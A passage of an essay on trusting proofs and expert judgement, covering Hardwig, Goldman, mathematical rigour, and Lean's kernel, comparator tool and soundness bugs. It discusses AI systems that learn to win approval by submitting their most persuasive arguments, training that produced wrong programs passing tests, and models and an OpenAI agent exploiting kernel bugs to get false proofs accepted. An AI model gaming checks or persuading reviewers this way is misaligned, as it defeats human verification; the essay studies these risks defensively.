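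The claim that people must judge arguments also doesn't specify which people. Someone can trust Lean without having read its code, because they trust others who have. John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to think someone else does. He adds that these reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. When a patient learns that a doctor has evidence for a diagnosis, the case for the diagnosis is no stronger than before. The chain of trust therefore has to end with someone who has the evidence.

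Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors that reported measurements of short-lived particles. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 on collecting data, then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that mattered. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper, and the experimenters could not have made the changes to theory that their results might require. No one person judged the whole argument. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the community knows them.

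Hardwig thinks laypeople should usually defer to experts, even when they still find their own objections convincing. He makes an exception for experts who are biased or dishonest. Suspicions of bias or dishonesty matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments themselves. An AI system that has learned to win approval resembles an expert with a stake in being believed, so Hardwig's exception would often apply to it.

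Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that Hardwig makes a layperson's trust sound blind. He describes five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree, how qualified third parties rate them (including through credentials), signs of self-interest or bias, and their track records.

A novice usually cannot check experts' premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as modest evidence of expertise. He is warier of quick and smooth replies, which may only reflect practice in debating. Speed is even weaker evidence with AI systems, since the ones Hackenburg and colleagues tested answered almost at once.

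Agreement is useful only under a condition that Goldman states exactly. Suppose that expert X believes a claim and that expert Y then agrees:

**odds after both agree = odds before × (chance that X believes it if true ÷ chance if false) × (chance that Y agrees with X if true ÷ chance if false)**

If Y is a disciple who agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the last ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence, nor would the agreement of a thousand such disciples. Y's agreement is evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Credentials have a related weakness, because they largely record agreement with the people who award them.

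Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the best evidence of all. In 2001 an ordinary person could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else can follow the calculations. People could assess an AI system this way without being persuaded by its arguments, but only on questions whose answers eventually become easy to check.

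Some philosophers reply that a novice would need real expertise to apply Goldman's tests well enough. Moti Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts that experts deserve so much deference. He cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts have much the same biases. If he is right, a title or a degree is poor evidence by itself, and a record of checked answers matters more.

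### Whether human judgement becomes the ground truth

Even if the defenders are right that people must judge an argument for every method, human judgement need not be the ground truth for every verdict the method gives. A nurse trusts a thermometer because of arguments about how thermometers work, or because she trusts people who know those arguments. If a patient's forehead feels feverish but the thermometer shows no fever, she goes by the thermometer. The thermometer can correct her judgement about a particular patient even though people relied on human judgement to decide that thermometers work. Similarly, a mathematician who found a written proof convincing would look for a gap if Lean rejected the corresponding step.

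The defenders can answer that people keep a veto. If the thermometer read 20°C for a patient who was sitting up and talking, the nurse would throw it away. But she would be rejecting it because the reading conflicted with other things she knew. She would not be entitled to ignore it whenever she found an argument for a different temperature persuasive.

The difference matters most when an AI system chooses which arguments people see. The judge from the earlier example accepts 90% of arguments for true claims and 10% of arguments for false ones. This judge can either assess the system's argument for each claim, or assess one argument for trusting a checking method and then use the method to check the claims. Suppose half of all proposed methods are good and accept no false claims, while the other half are bad and accept all of them. The table shows the average share of false claims that are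 accepted, assuming all errors are independent.

| What people judge | System tries 1 argument | System tries 20 arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The system's argument for every claim | 10% | 88% |
| One argument for the method, which the system did not write | 10% | 10% |
| The same argument for the method, with two independent judges who both accept it | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| The system's own argument for the method | 10% | 47% |

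When people approve a method because of an argument that the system did not write, the system's later attempts don't affect that decision. A second judge improves the odds further. Many people can also spend years criticising one argument, which nobody could do for thousands of separate outputs.

The averages don't show a disadvantage of the second row, where there is a 90% chance that no false claims get through and a 10% chance that all of them do. A mistake about the method can do more damage than a mistake about one claim, because it affects every verdict that depends on the method.

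Judging the method once also fails if the method has a weakness that the system can find. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the researchers chose the two simple tests themselves, without a model persuading them, but training still produced wrong programs that passed. People therefore have to judge the argument that the method will work even when a system is searching for the method's weaknesses, and a good record on ordinary cases doesn't establish that.

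Some judgements have to be made anew for each case. Each new theorem needs its own formal statement, and someone has to decide whether the statement matches the original claim. If the AI system writes the statement, it can try several and submit the one people are most likely to accept. People are then judging selected outputs again, although a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

The regress argument does show that no check can remove human judgement altogether. People still have to choose a method, decide whether it suits the question and work out what its result means. But they can make many of these decisions in advance, slowly and with help from others, using arguments that the system under test had no part in writing. They lose much of that protection if they ask the same system to design the check and explain why they should trust it, as in the last row of the table.

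## The case that a proof is what mathematicians can read and accept

Human judgement of arguments is more likely to serve as ground truth in mathematics than in any other field. Mathematicians have judged one another's arguments for more than two thousand years, and they seldom disagree for long about whether a theorem holds. They usually judge proofs written in ordinary prose and symbols, like Knuth's. Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about why readers' acceptance of such a proof should count for so much. Some treat acceptance as evidence that a formal proof exists, even if nobody has written one. Others think a proof gets its authority from the community that reads, uses and repairs it.

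### What a written proof leaves out

A standard textbook proof that √2 is irrational takes only a few lines. If √2 were a fraction, we could write it as a/b in lowest terms, so that a² = 2b². Then a² is even, so a is even, say a = 2c. Substituting gives b² = 2c², so b is even too, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms.

Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, uses this example to show what readers do when they check a proof. Most of the steps are obvious to a beginning student, but the step from "a² is even" to "a is even" may not be. The student then has to prove it themselves. If a were odd, it would be 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and its square, 4k² + 4k + 1, would be odd too. Hamami says authors may leave out a step like this if readers with the usual training can fill it in within a reasonable time.

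A formal proof cannot have such gaps. It has to establish that every whole number is even or odd and justify each line of algebra. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, notes that even a straightforward result in elementary number theory can require thousands of inferences from the axioms of set theory. Few readers would find the idea of the proof among them. Even ordinary papers are long compared with conversation between experts. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, says that one specialist can often explain a major new theorem to another in minutes, but the same proof takes an hour to present in a talk, or 15 to 20 pages in a paper that takes hours or days to read.

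### How a reader could know that a formal proof exists

The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane described a written proof as a sketch detailed enough to make translation into a formal proof routine. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name, thought the translation would be no more than "an exercise of patience". Hamami calls this the standard view, on which a written proof is rigorous if and only if someone could routinely translate it into a formal one. He describes the view as almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians.

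Mathematicians almost never carry out the translation, and most of them could not list the axioms. Hamami argues that they can still judge rigour because of their training. A student begins with a few accepted facts and simple rules such as modus ponens. Each theorem they learn gives them a new rule that they can apply in a single step, such as "if a² is even, a is even". To check a proof, they break its steps into smaller ones until each is an instance of a rule they know. Earlier rules justify every later one, so somebody could keep replacing rules with the steps they stand for until they reached the axioms. A reader who has checked a proof this way therefore has reason to believe that a full derivation from the axioms exists. Hamami concedes that this works only if mathematicians do check proofs this way, which evidence could show to be false.

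Jody Azzouni, as Avigad reports him, holds more cautiously that mathematicians would reject a written proof if they found that no formal proof could reproduce it, but that they can know the theorem without being able to produce the formal proof. In his view, they reason with larger packages of inference, which may have no formal description. Avigad objects that this doesn't explain why a written proof is a reliable sign that a formal one exists.

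Avigad accepts the standard view but thinks it has a serious problem, because a single wrong inference ruins a formal proof. A reader with a 1% chance of misjudging each step has about a 37% chance of judging every step correctly in a proof of 100 steps, 13% for 200 steps and less than 2% for 400. For a 90% chance over 1,000 steps, the reader could misjudge only about one step in 10,000. A written proof gives the reader less information than a formal one and relies on earlier papers that may contain errors.

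Mathematicians nevertheless seem to get most theorems right. Avigad attributes this to their writing proofs in ways that make errors less likely and less damaging, such as dividing a long argument into lemmas (smaller results proved along the way) that readers can test separately. The calculation also counts any error as fatal to the proof, but readers can often repair an error, as they would repair Knuth's misprinted condition.

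Yehuda Rav, a critic of the standard view, thinks readers depend on something no formal system captures. When an author writes that one statement follows from another, readers have to work out why from what the terms mean and what they know of the subject. Avigad replies that this would make it hard to explain why accepted mathematics can usually be formalised when people try. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, answers that Avigad's observations about how mathematicians avoid errors don't undermine the critics' position, and are close to what the critics had wanted someone to write.

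Another critic, in *Accepted proofs* (2023), suggests that on Avigad's view a result by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze became a theorem only when Lean accepted it. But Avigad requires only that a formal proof exists, and one can exist before anyone finds it, just as a prime number can. Lean's acceptance showed people that this result had one.

On the standard view, human acceptance of a proof is a fallible measurement of something else, so it is not ground truth.

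### Proofs that a community reads, uses and repairs

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that social processes make mathematics trustworthy. An author shows a proof to colleagues. If it interests them, they referee it, teach it, restate it in their own terms and use it to prove other things, and each of these activities is another chance to find an error. The three were arguing against the idea that formal proofs could make computer programs trustworthy. They said those proofs were so long and dull that nobody would ever read or discuss them.

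They describe an American and a Japanese team of topologists who published contradictory results. The teams exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, though at least one proof had to be wrong. The evidence favoured one answer only after a third group reached it by a different proof.

Extra readers help for the same reason that extra judges do. If each careful reader has an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw, one referee misses it 70% of the time, but ten readers all miss it less than 3% of the time. This improvement depends on people continuing to read the proof, and De Millo, Lipton and Perlis acknowledged that mathematicians ignore most published theorems.

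Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal, describes much the same process from his own experience. As a student he found that knowledge of a subject was mainly in the minds of the people working on it. They knew which published theorems were false and which accepted ideas had no written source. Thurston thinks people are poor at checking whether a proof is formally correct but "quite good at detecting potential weaknesses or flaws". When he circulated notes on three-dimensional spaces to about 1,200 people, they told him that a seminar might need three weeks to work out the details of one section.

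The same dependence on living experts can make knowledge easy to lose. Thurston's early papers on foliations, another geometric subject, assumed background that few readers had. Mathematicians soon left the field, and by the time he wrote the essay he thought few people understood it as well as specialists once had. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn accuse him of neglecting the written record, which they regard as the ultimate goal of proof.

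Thurston cited Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of good judgement by experts, who quickly believed it was basically correct because of its main ideas. The theorem was true, but the proof they believed had a serious flaw, which a reviewer later found and Wiles took another year to fix, as Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* recounts.

### Lakatos and the polyhedron formula

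Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue set in a classroom, follows a single theorem through repeated criticism. It concerns polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, and states that V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers this proof:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. F has fallen by one, so V − E + F should now equal 1.
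2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Take triangles away from the outside, one at a time and in a suitable order. Each removal takes either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. The total again stays the same.
4. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

For the cube, the total is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1 after the first step. Drawing a diagonal across each of the five squares makes ten triangles, and the total is still 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.

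A solid picture frame with mitred corners is a counterexample. It has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 0 instead of 2. The proof fails at the first step, because a frame with one face missing still has a hole through the middle and won't stretch flat. The class could declare that a picture frame is not a polyhedron, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. He prefers to add the failed step to the theorem as a condition, so that the formula applies only to polyhedra that stretch flat with one face removed.

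Even the repaired theorem is too broad. A cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of one face meets the new condition but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The second step requires that a line drawn across a face divide it in two, but a line drawn across the ring-shaped face around the small cube does not. The theorem therefore needs a condition on the faces as well.

At the start of this discussion, nobody could have translated the theorem into a formal language, because the participants had not settled what a polyhedron was. They found a suitable definition by criticising the proof. The standard view applies once the definitions are fixed, and it explains much less about how people arrive at them.

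*Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) distinguishes global counterexamples, which refute a conjecture, from local ones, which refute a step in its proof. The picture frame is both. A proof can also contain a false step even though its theorem is true, and the best-known example is Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem.

### The four colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kempe, an English barrister and mathematician, published a proof in 1879. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, which follows from the polyhedron formula. Kempe set that country aside, coloured the rest of the map, and then tried to recolour it so that one of the four colours was available for the missing country.

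Suppose the uncoloured country has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. Kempe considered the chain of red and blue countries connected to the red neighbour. If this chain doesn't reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it frees red for the uncoloured country. If it does, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow along the chain that starts at the green neighbour frees green. A country with five neighbours may need two swaps. Kempe showed that each was safe by itself, but he missed that the first can break the chain that makes the second safe.

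In 1890, eleven years later, Percy Heawood published a map that exposed the flaw. The map can be coloured with four colours, so it refuted Kempe's argument but not the theorem. Heawood used the sound part of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice, and later proofs of the four colour theorem developed Kempe's ideas further. This supports the claim in *Epistemic Value of Proof* that a proof can have value without being correct.

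If acceptance by the community made an argument a proof, Kempe's argument would have been a proof until 1890. Mathematicians say it never was one, which fits the standard view better. The social view is more convincing as an account of how people find errors, although finding this one took eleven years.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a new proof of the four colour theorem in 1976. They showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries, and a computer checked that no smallest counterexample could contain any of them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey this proof, meaning read it through and follow it as a whole. He argued that mathematicians were relying on a report of what a machine had done, so they had let a kind of experiment into mathematics and changed what they meant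 by "proof".

Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, whose early proofs people can follow. Later, Simon only reports having checked results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and mathematicians begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer had the same form, though people have better grounds for trusting computers. Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede have since examined the related problem of AI proofs that nobody has read.

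Thurston thought that few of Appel and Haken's critics doubted the result, and that most wanted to understand why it was true. A later computer-checked proof reduced the risk of a programming error but did not give them that understanding.

### What the Kepler referees would certify

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1993 a journal published a 100-page proof by Wu-Yi Hsiang. According to the National Academies, readers soon found errors, and most mathematicians do not accept the proof, though Hsiang stands by it.

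Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced another proof in 1998, with hundreds of pages of argument and large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. Avigad recounts in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that the referees took more than four years to begin work in earnest, and warned that they lacked the resources to vouch for the code. Every claim they checked in detail was essentially correct, and they came to believe strongly in the approach, but they would not certify the whole proof. The editor Robert MacPherson told Hales that they never would, because they had "run out of energy".

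The full proof nevertheless appeared in print in 2006. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) reports that the editors of the *Annals* adopted a policy under which referees might not check computer code line by line, but would examine how the authors had guarded against errors. For the Kepler conjecture, refereeing had therefore let through a proof that most experts now reject and failed to certify one whose conclusion was true.

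Hales had meanwhile started a project to produce a formal proof, partly to bypass the referees. It finished in 2014 after about 20 person-years of work and half a million lines of code. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors and one more significant one. The referees' belief in the theorem had been justified, even though they could not check every step.

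The project poses a problem for the standard view, because nobody would call this translation routine. The team also formalised a substantially different proof, which divides space in a new way, and they say they cannot claim to have verified the original. Their work establishes the theorem without showing that the 1998 proof was rigorous in Hamami's sense.

### Voevodsky's errors

Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields medallist, described an error in an algebraic geometry paper he had written in 1992–93. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the subject in Princeton while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that he could not save the lemma as stated. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for every application, and a corrected argument appeared in 2006.

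Reusing the lemma hadn't exposed the mistake, probably because the applications never needed its false part. Using a result tests only what the user needs from it. An exceptional mathematician found the flaw only by checking line by line.

A second error lasted longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument that a 1990 theorem by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov was false. He had a counterexample but had not found the faulty step in their proof. Voevodsky went through the details for years and, according to Nautilus, remained convinced that the theorem was correct. He changed his mind only in 2013. For fifteen years, experts had found two contradictory arguments convincing.

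Voevodsky said his experience with the first error scared him. He began to explore formalisation in 2002 and worked on it until his death. His obituary, *In Memoriam* (2018), describes his hope that mathematicians would one day no longer have to worry about mistakes in earlier work.

### Tao on digesting proofs

These cases come from a time when proofs were scarce. In his essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) considers what happens if AI makes proofs abundant. He divides problem solving into five stages: producing a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and building it into the standard theory of the field. AI may greatly speed up the early stages, but the later ones depend on people, who cannot keep up. Tao calls the resulting backlog "proof indigestion".

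A website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, and for a substantial number of them, no expert has volunteered to check the proof. Some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to check them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts together. The Indian Express reports that three were removed the next day because a sign error in one invalidated two others that depended on it. Of the remaining 719, 300 had main results formalised in Lean, and 419 did not have that check.

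Tao also thinks that a proof can be too well written. Human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that show readers where to slow down. AI-generated text can make hard and routine steps look equally easy. As a young man, Tao was frustrated by Jean Bourgain's papers, but he says he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through them.

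Tao warned more directly in a Live Science interview that bad mathematicians used to be bad mathematical writers, who emphasised the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal". Suppose that 80% of sound manuscripts and 10% of unsound ones were once well written. Good writing would then have multiplied the odds that a manuscript was sound by eight. If AI raises the 10% to 80%, good writing no longer changes the odds. Referees who used good writing to decide which manuscripts to read closely would have to read many more of them closely.

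### What refereeing adds

Tao expects AI to help journals filter submissions but does not believe it can replace human referees. Besides looking for errors, referees consider whether a result is new, whether the paper credits earlier work, whether other people can follow the argument and whether it is worth their time. When referees accept a paper, they also begin the process by which other mathematicians learn from it and build on it. Tao would refuse publication unless the authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on their results. He regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. On the standard view, such a proof could be perfectly rigorous, so Tao is asking for more than rigour.

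Refereeing cannot guarantee that anyone has checked every step. *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (2023) observes that mathematicians count a proof as valid if they believe each step would pass a check, and that in practice they form that belief through peer review, circulated drafts and seminars. Each coauthor may understand only part of the argument, as with Hardwig's physics paper. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes formal proof, told Live Science that this happens in mathematics papers with 20 authors. In experiments, mathematicians have disagreed about whether even short proofs are valid.

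Referees have also mostly checked proofs by mathematicians who wanted to be right and would have been embarrassed by a public error. Kempe, Wiles and Voevodsky all made honest mistakes, and Wiles and Voevodsky did much of the work to fix their own. The referees' record is therefore weak evidence of how well they would check proofs from a system that submits only the most convincing of its many attempts.

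## The case for computer-checked proof as an independent standard

Advocates of formal proof say that a proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on how convincing an argument is, because the program applies fixed rules regardless of how confident the prose is or how famous the author is. A system would then gain nothing by submitting only its most convincing attempts. In *When is a computer proof a proof?*, Paulson (2023) writes that getting a machine to accept a proof is usually much harder than convincing a knowledgeable mathematician, and that machine proofs suffer from too much detail rather than from gaps.

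In the earlier example, a human judge accepted about 88% of false claims when the system tried 20 arguments for each. A checker that never accepts an invalid proof would accept none of them, even after 20 million tries. In practice, checking is less reliable because programmers make mistakes and people can give a checker the wrong statement to check. The case for computer-checked proof therefore depends on how much people have to trust besides the checker's rules, and on whether they can examine what they are trusting.

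### How Lean checks a proof

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type Nat, which is the type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean treats statements as types too, and a proof of a statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To check a proof, Lean works out the expression's type and checks that it matches the statement.

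Achilles's argument to the Tortoise, with the first premise that he added, makes a short example. In Lean, it looks like this:

```
theorem achilles (A B Z : Prop) (c : A ∧ B → Z) (a : A) (b : B) : Z :=
  c ⟨a, b⟩
```

The first line is the statement. A, B and Z can be any propositions, c is a proof that A and B together imply Z, a is a proof of A, and b is a proof of B. The Z after the last colon is the conclusion. The second line is the proof, which joins a and b into a pair and applies c to that pair.

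Lean then has to fill in what the writer left implicit. De Moura, Avigad and colleagues (2015), in *Elaboration in Dependent Type Theory*, call this elaboration, the passage from a partly specified expression to a completely precise one. Here the elaborator works out that the angle brackets must stand for And.intro, the rule that combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". It passes the result to the kernel, which checks it from the inside out:

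| Expression | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a | A | Given in the statement |
| b | B | Given in the statement |
| And.intro a b | A ∧ B | And.intro needs proofs of A and B, and has them |
| c | A ∧ B → Z | Given in the statement |
| c (And.intro a b) | Z | c needs a proof of A ∧ B, and has one |

The last type matches the conclusion, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the second line were "c a", it would apply c to a proof of A, but c takes a proof of A ∧ B, so Lean would reject the proof.

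Some steps also need calculation. The term rfl proves that anything equals itself, and the kernel accepts it as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 because both sides reduce to the same number.

People seldom write full terms by hand. They use tactics, small programs that simplify an expression or search for a proof. The Lean Language Reference explains that bugs in tactics do not threaten Lean's soundness, because the kernel checks the term that each tactic produces. For the same reason, mistakes by a language model that writes proofs do not threaten soundness either. If the model hallucinates a lemma, the proof will fail because the kernel will not find the lemma.

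### Why the checker should be small

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, connects this design with the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began work on Automath, an early proof-checking system, in the 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces complete proofs in a small language that a simple, separate program can check, however complicated its methods of finding them. Users can then ignore bugs in the search and worry only about bugs in the checker.

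Pollack (1997) explains in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* that nobody can follow a formal proof of a major theorem in full, but someone can read a simple checker, understand why it accepts only correct steps, and so have a reason to believe any proof it accepts. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light has fewer than 500 lines of code, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*. Reading the checker helps less when it is as long as the proofs. Pollack repeats a remark by J Moore, one of the creators of the prover NQTHM, that for years its code was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs.

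De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected that a machine-checked proof cannot gain credibility gradually, as an ordinary theorem does. Pollack agrees with them about ordinary theorems but thinks machine-checked proofs can gain credibility gradually too. Different people can recheck the same proof file with different programs, and experts can referee those programs as they would a paper. One checker can be used for any number of proofs, so it is worth refereeing carefully.

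Pollack adds that no program can decide whether a proved formula means what somebody claims, because the claim is in ordinary language.

### Axioms

A proof in Lean may rest on axioms, which are statements declared true without proof. Three axioms are standard. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, another lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, and the third lets them choose an element from any nonempty collection. But anyone can declare another axiom, including the theorem they want to prove. Lean also provides a placeholder, sorry, for unfinished parts of a proof. In the editor, a theorem can have the blue ticks that mark a completed check even though a lemma it depends on contains sorry. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends the command #print axioms, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any introduced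 by unfinished lemmas.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list matters. It presents a few lines of code that Lean marked as a proof of the theorem. The code exploits a mismatch between the logical definition and the compiled version of a Lean function that extracts part of a text string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely high position, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Together, the two results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

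Lean lets a proof use compiled code, which is faster than the kernel's own calculation, but only through an extra axiom. The false proof's list of axioms contained the three standard ones and a fourth with "native_decide" in its name, so anyone who printed the list would have known that the proof depended on the compiler. Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault.

### Bugs in the kernel

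The kernel can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Both the official Lean kernel, written in C++, and Chris Bailey's separately written Rust kernel, nanoda, accepted Kumar's proof.

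The proof exploited a different bug in each. According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the official kernel failed to check one part of certain type definitions. Nanoda checked that part but failed to check a name in another kind of expression, and the proof contained an expression of that kind in the part the official kernel skipped. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed by then, so Nanoda accepted the proof only in a week-old version.

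Developers fixed three more faults in August, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes:

| Fault | Official kernel | Nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| One part of some type definitions went unchecked | Accepted a false proof | Accepted it in a week-old version, because of a different bug |
| The answer to a question could depend on earlier questions | Accepted a false proof | Rejected it |
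| A test for whether something is a proposition was incomplete | Accepted a false proof | Accepted it |
| A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow | Could have accepted a false proof | Not affected |

The fault in the second row shows how subtle these mistakes can be. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal by definition. It may accept that x equals y and that y equals z but not that x equals z, which on its own only makes it reject some valid proofs. To save time, however, the kernel stored its results in a way that joined such chains together. It could then reject the equality of x and z when it checked that pair alone, but accept it after checking the other two pairs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the fault using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent used it to build two false proofs.

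Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The table supports this except in the third row, so Nanoda is a largely but not completely independent check on the official kernel.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a third kernel, written in Lean, that runs 20–50% slower than the original. This kernel had the bug behind the Collatz proof because it copies the official kernel's treatment of type definitions. For this reason, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says it isn't really an independent implementation. But Lean's developers believe it does not have the bug in the third row, which nanoda shared. If they are right, anyone who required current versions of all three kernels to agree would have rejected the false proofs in every row.

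These cases weaken a common reason for trusting the kernel, that people have used it for years without trouble. Only code that sends a definition straight to the kernel could reach the bug behind the Collatz proof. People trying to prove theorems rarely write such code, but a model that searches for any way to get a proof accepted might. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug in July with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's documentation now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead.

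It recommends a tool called comparator for such proofs. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and the AI system supplies a file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, which keeps any hostile code away from the rest of the computer. It then checks that the statement and all the definitions in it match the trusted copy, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. Reservoir's *Comparator* explains that users can also turn on nanoda, a second kernel, so that a false proof passes only if both kernels accept it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the bug behind the Collatz proof could be exploited even through comparator.

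After fixing a kernel, people can rerun it on every earlier proof, as they can with a repaired test, and this takes little time. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, had about 1.8 million lines of code in May 2025 (de Moura, 2025, *Verified Collaboration*). The official kernel rechecks the library in 33.7 minutes, and nanoda does so in 16 minutes (Lean Kernel Arena, *Test "mathlib"*).

### Consistency and Gödel's theorem

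Even a kernel that follows its rules perfectly is useless if the rules contradict one another, because every statement then has a proof. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, a 1971 ancestor of Lean's logic, allowed a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard showed that this led to a contradiction. Lean avoids the problem by arranging types in an endless series of levels, each of which belongs to the next.

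Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits how anyone could prove that the rules contain no other contradiction. Under this theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can check its proofs. So nobody can prove in Lean that the whole of Lean's logic is consistent, unless it is inconsistent, in which case Lean could prove anything. Such a proof would therefore give no reassurance, because an inconsistent system could produce it too.

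The theorem does not show that Lean's logic or any particular proof is doubtful. It allows a logic to be proved consistent in a stronger system. In his 2019 master's thesis, Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent together with axioms for certain very large infinite sets. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, used it to prove that a weaker version of its logic, without infinite sets, is consistent. He then added a stronger axiom to prove the full version consistent. Someone who doubts the stronger axioms will not find these proofs persuasive. Mathematicians accept the axioms of set theory partly because they have used them for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is an argument from experience that people have to judge.

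Gödel's theorem also doesn't prevent us from proving that a checker's code follows its rules, which is a separate question from whether the rules are consistent. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean partly for this purpose. He defines Lean's rules mathematically and has proved parts of the checker correct. A proof about one part of a program doesn't rule out bugs in another, as the copied treatment of type definitions shows. Candle, a 2022 version of HOL Light, has a more complete proof that extends down to the machine code.

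Any such proof is itself too long to read, so people have to trust some checker when they accept it. Pollack points out that this leaves the original question of how to trust a checker unanswered. People can at least also run the proof through an unrelated checker with a much simpler kernel, so that a single bug would have to affect both checkers for a faulty proof to be accepted.

### Compilers and hardware

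People read a proof checker's source code, but the computer runs a translation of it into machine instructions. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" showed how the translation can do things the source code doesn't. He altered a compiler, the program that does the translating, so that it would insert a secret way in whenever it translated the program that checks passwords. He then altered it to recognise its own source code and insert both changes again. Once this compiler had been built, he could delete both changes from its source code. Anyone who read the source code of the compiler and the password program would then find nothing wrong, but the compiler would still insert the secret way in. The same trick could make a proof checker accept one chosen false theorem.

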